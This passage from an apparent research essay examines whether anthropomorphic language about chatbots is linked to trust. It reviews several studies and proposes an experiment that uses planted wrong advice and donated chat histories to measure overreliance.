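The experiments give only limited support to the first explanation. A warmer chatbot seemed more humanlike and more trustworthy, but it is unclear whether people trusted it because it seemed humanlike. Affective empathy and personal topics also made the chatbot seem more humanlike but didn't raise trust, which suggests that seeming humanlike isn't enough.

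The same experiment gives some support to the second explanation. When Kadambi and colleagues made the chatbot more competent, participants rated it 0.86 points warmer and felt closer to it, even though the instructions about warmth were varied separately. So some people in the metaphor study may have called AI a wise friend because it had given them good answers. This would explain warm wording better than humanlike wording, because competence didn't significantly change how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

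Frequent use could also produce both the metaphors and the trust, since people who get good results keep using a chatbot and grow familiar with it. Cheng and colleagues tried to account for use, but they measured it by asking which of eight chatbot names people had heard of or used. The list included both Bard and Gemini, Google's old and new names for the same chatbot. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for four hours a day could score lower than someone who has read about all eight and tried none. The connection between metaphors and trust may still be partly due to frequent use.

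Personality could also explain any link between this way of talking and trust. Anxiously attached users trusted ChatGPT more in Wang and colleagues' survey, and simulated users with that trait attributed a mind to the assistant more often. If real users do the same, people who write as if a chatbot has a mind will tend to trust it more, even if neither causes the other.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. In one, researchers would give people equally accurate chatbots that differ in how humanlike they seem, and see whether trust changes. In the other, everyone would use a chatbot with the same style for a few weeks, but some would get a more accurate version, and researchers would see whether those people start to write more warmly. Researchers could also randomly assign how much time people spend with the chatbot, although people who stick to an assigned hour a day will differ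 from those who drop out.

### A test of overreliance

The table shows where each study's measure of attribution or wording came from, and what the study compared it with:

| Study | Source of attribution or wording | Compared with | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Language: metaphors people gave | Stated trust and willingness to adopt AI | Trust |
| Wang and colleagues | Language: words in chats | Attachment style | Personality, with trust measured separately |
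| Phang and colleagues | Language: classifiers applied to chats | Seeing ChatGPT as a friend, amount of use | Relationship and use |
| Inie and colleagues | Language: descriptions the researchers wrote | Choice of the more trusted product | Trust |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Questionnaire: humanlikeness | Trust, rated after the same exchanges | Trust |
| Fang and colleagues | Questionnaire: perceptions of the chatbot | Emotional dependence | Dependence |
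| Colombatto and colleagues | Questionnaire: mental capacities | Taking advice | Reliance |

None of these studies compares the markers in a person's own chats with what that person does when a chatbot is wrong. The metaphor study comes closest on language and the advice study on behaviour, but they involved different people and different measures.

To make the comparison, researchers could ask people to donate their chat histories and then do a task with a chatbot. They would score at least 100 messages per person before seeing the task results. They should not count "you", "please" or requests for the chatbot's view, and they should score language that treats the chatbot as intelligent separately from language that treats it as having feelings.

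In the task, people would answer a question, see the chatbot's advice, and then give a final answer. Current chatbots get most everyday questions right, so the researchers would have to plant some wrong advice, on harmless subjects, and explain this to the participants afterwards. They should also let people look up the answer, to see who checks. The wrong advice is essential, as these three invented users show:

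| User | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Ben | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Cleo | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 17 of 20 |

Ana and Ben follow the chatbot's advice equally often, but Ben follows five times as much wrong advice. Cleo follows the most wrong advice of the three, although she uses right advice as well as Ana does. A study that reported only total advice taken would show no difference between Ana and Ben.

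Overreliance is clearest when someone first gives the right answer and then switches to the chatbot's wrong one. If a user was wrong from the start and the chatbot agreed, the advice may have made no difference. Researchers would also have to account for how much people know about the subject, because someone who knows little about geography is less likely to spot a geographical mistake.

The study would need about 390 people if the true correlation between the text score and following wrong advice is 0.2 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.6. Measurement noise would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.14, and a sample of that size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Because the most emotionally involved users are rare, the researchers should recruit additional heavy users and analyse them separately.

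The donated histories would also show how often each person used the chatbot and for what, which is far better than asking which products they have heard of. If users with more markers followed more wrong advice than others with the same amount of use and the same knowledge, the markers would have predictive validity, even if it remained unclear what those users believe about the chatbot's mind. If the difference disappeared after accounting for use, researchers could identify people at risk of overreliance from the hours they spend chatting, without analyzing their language.
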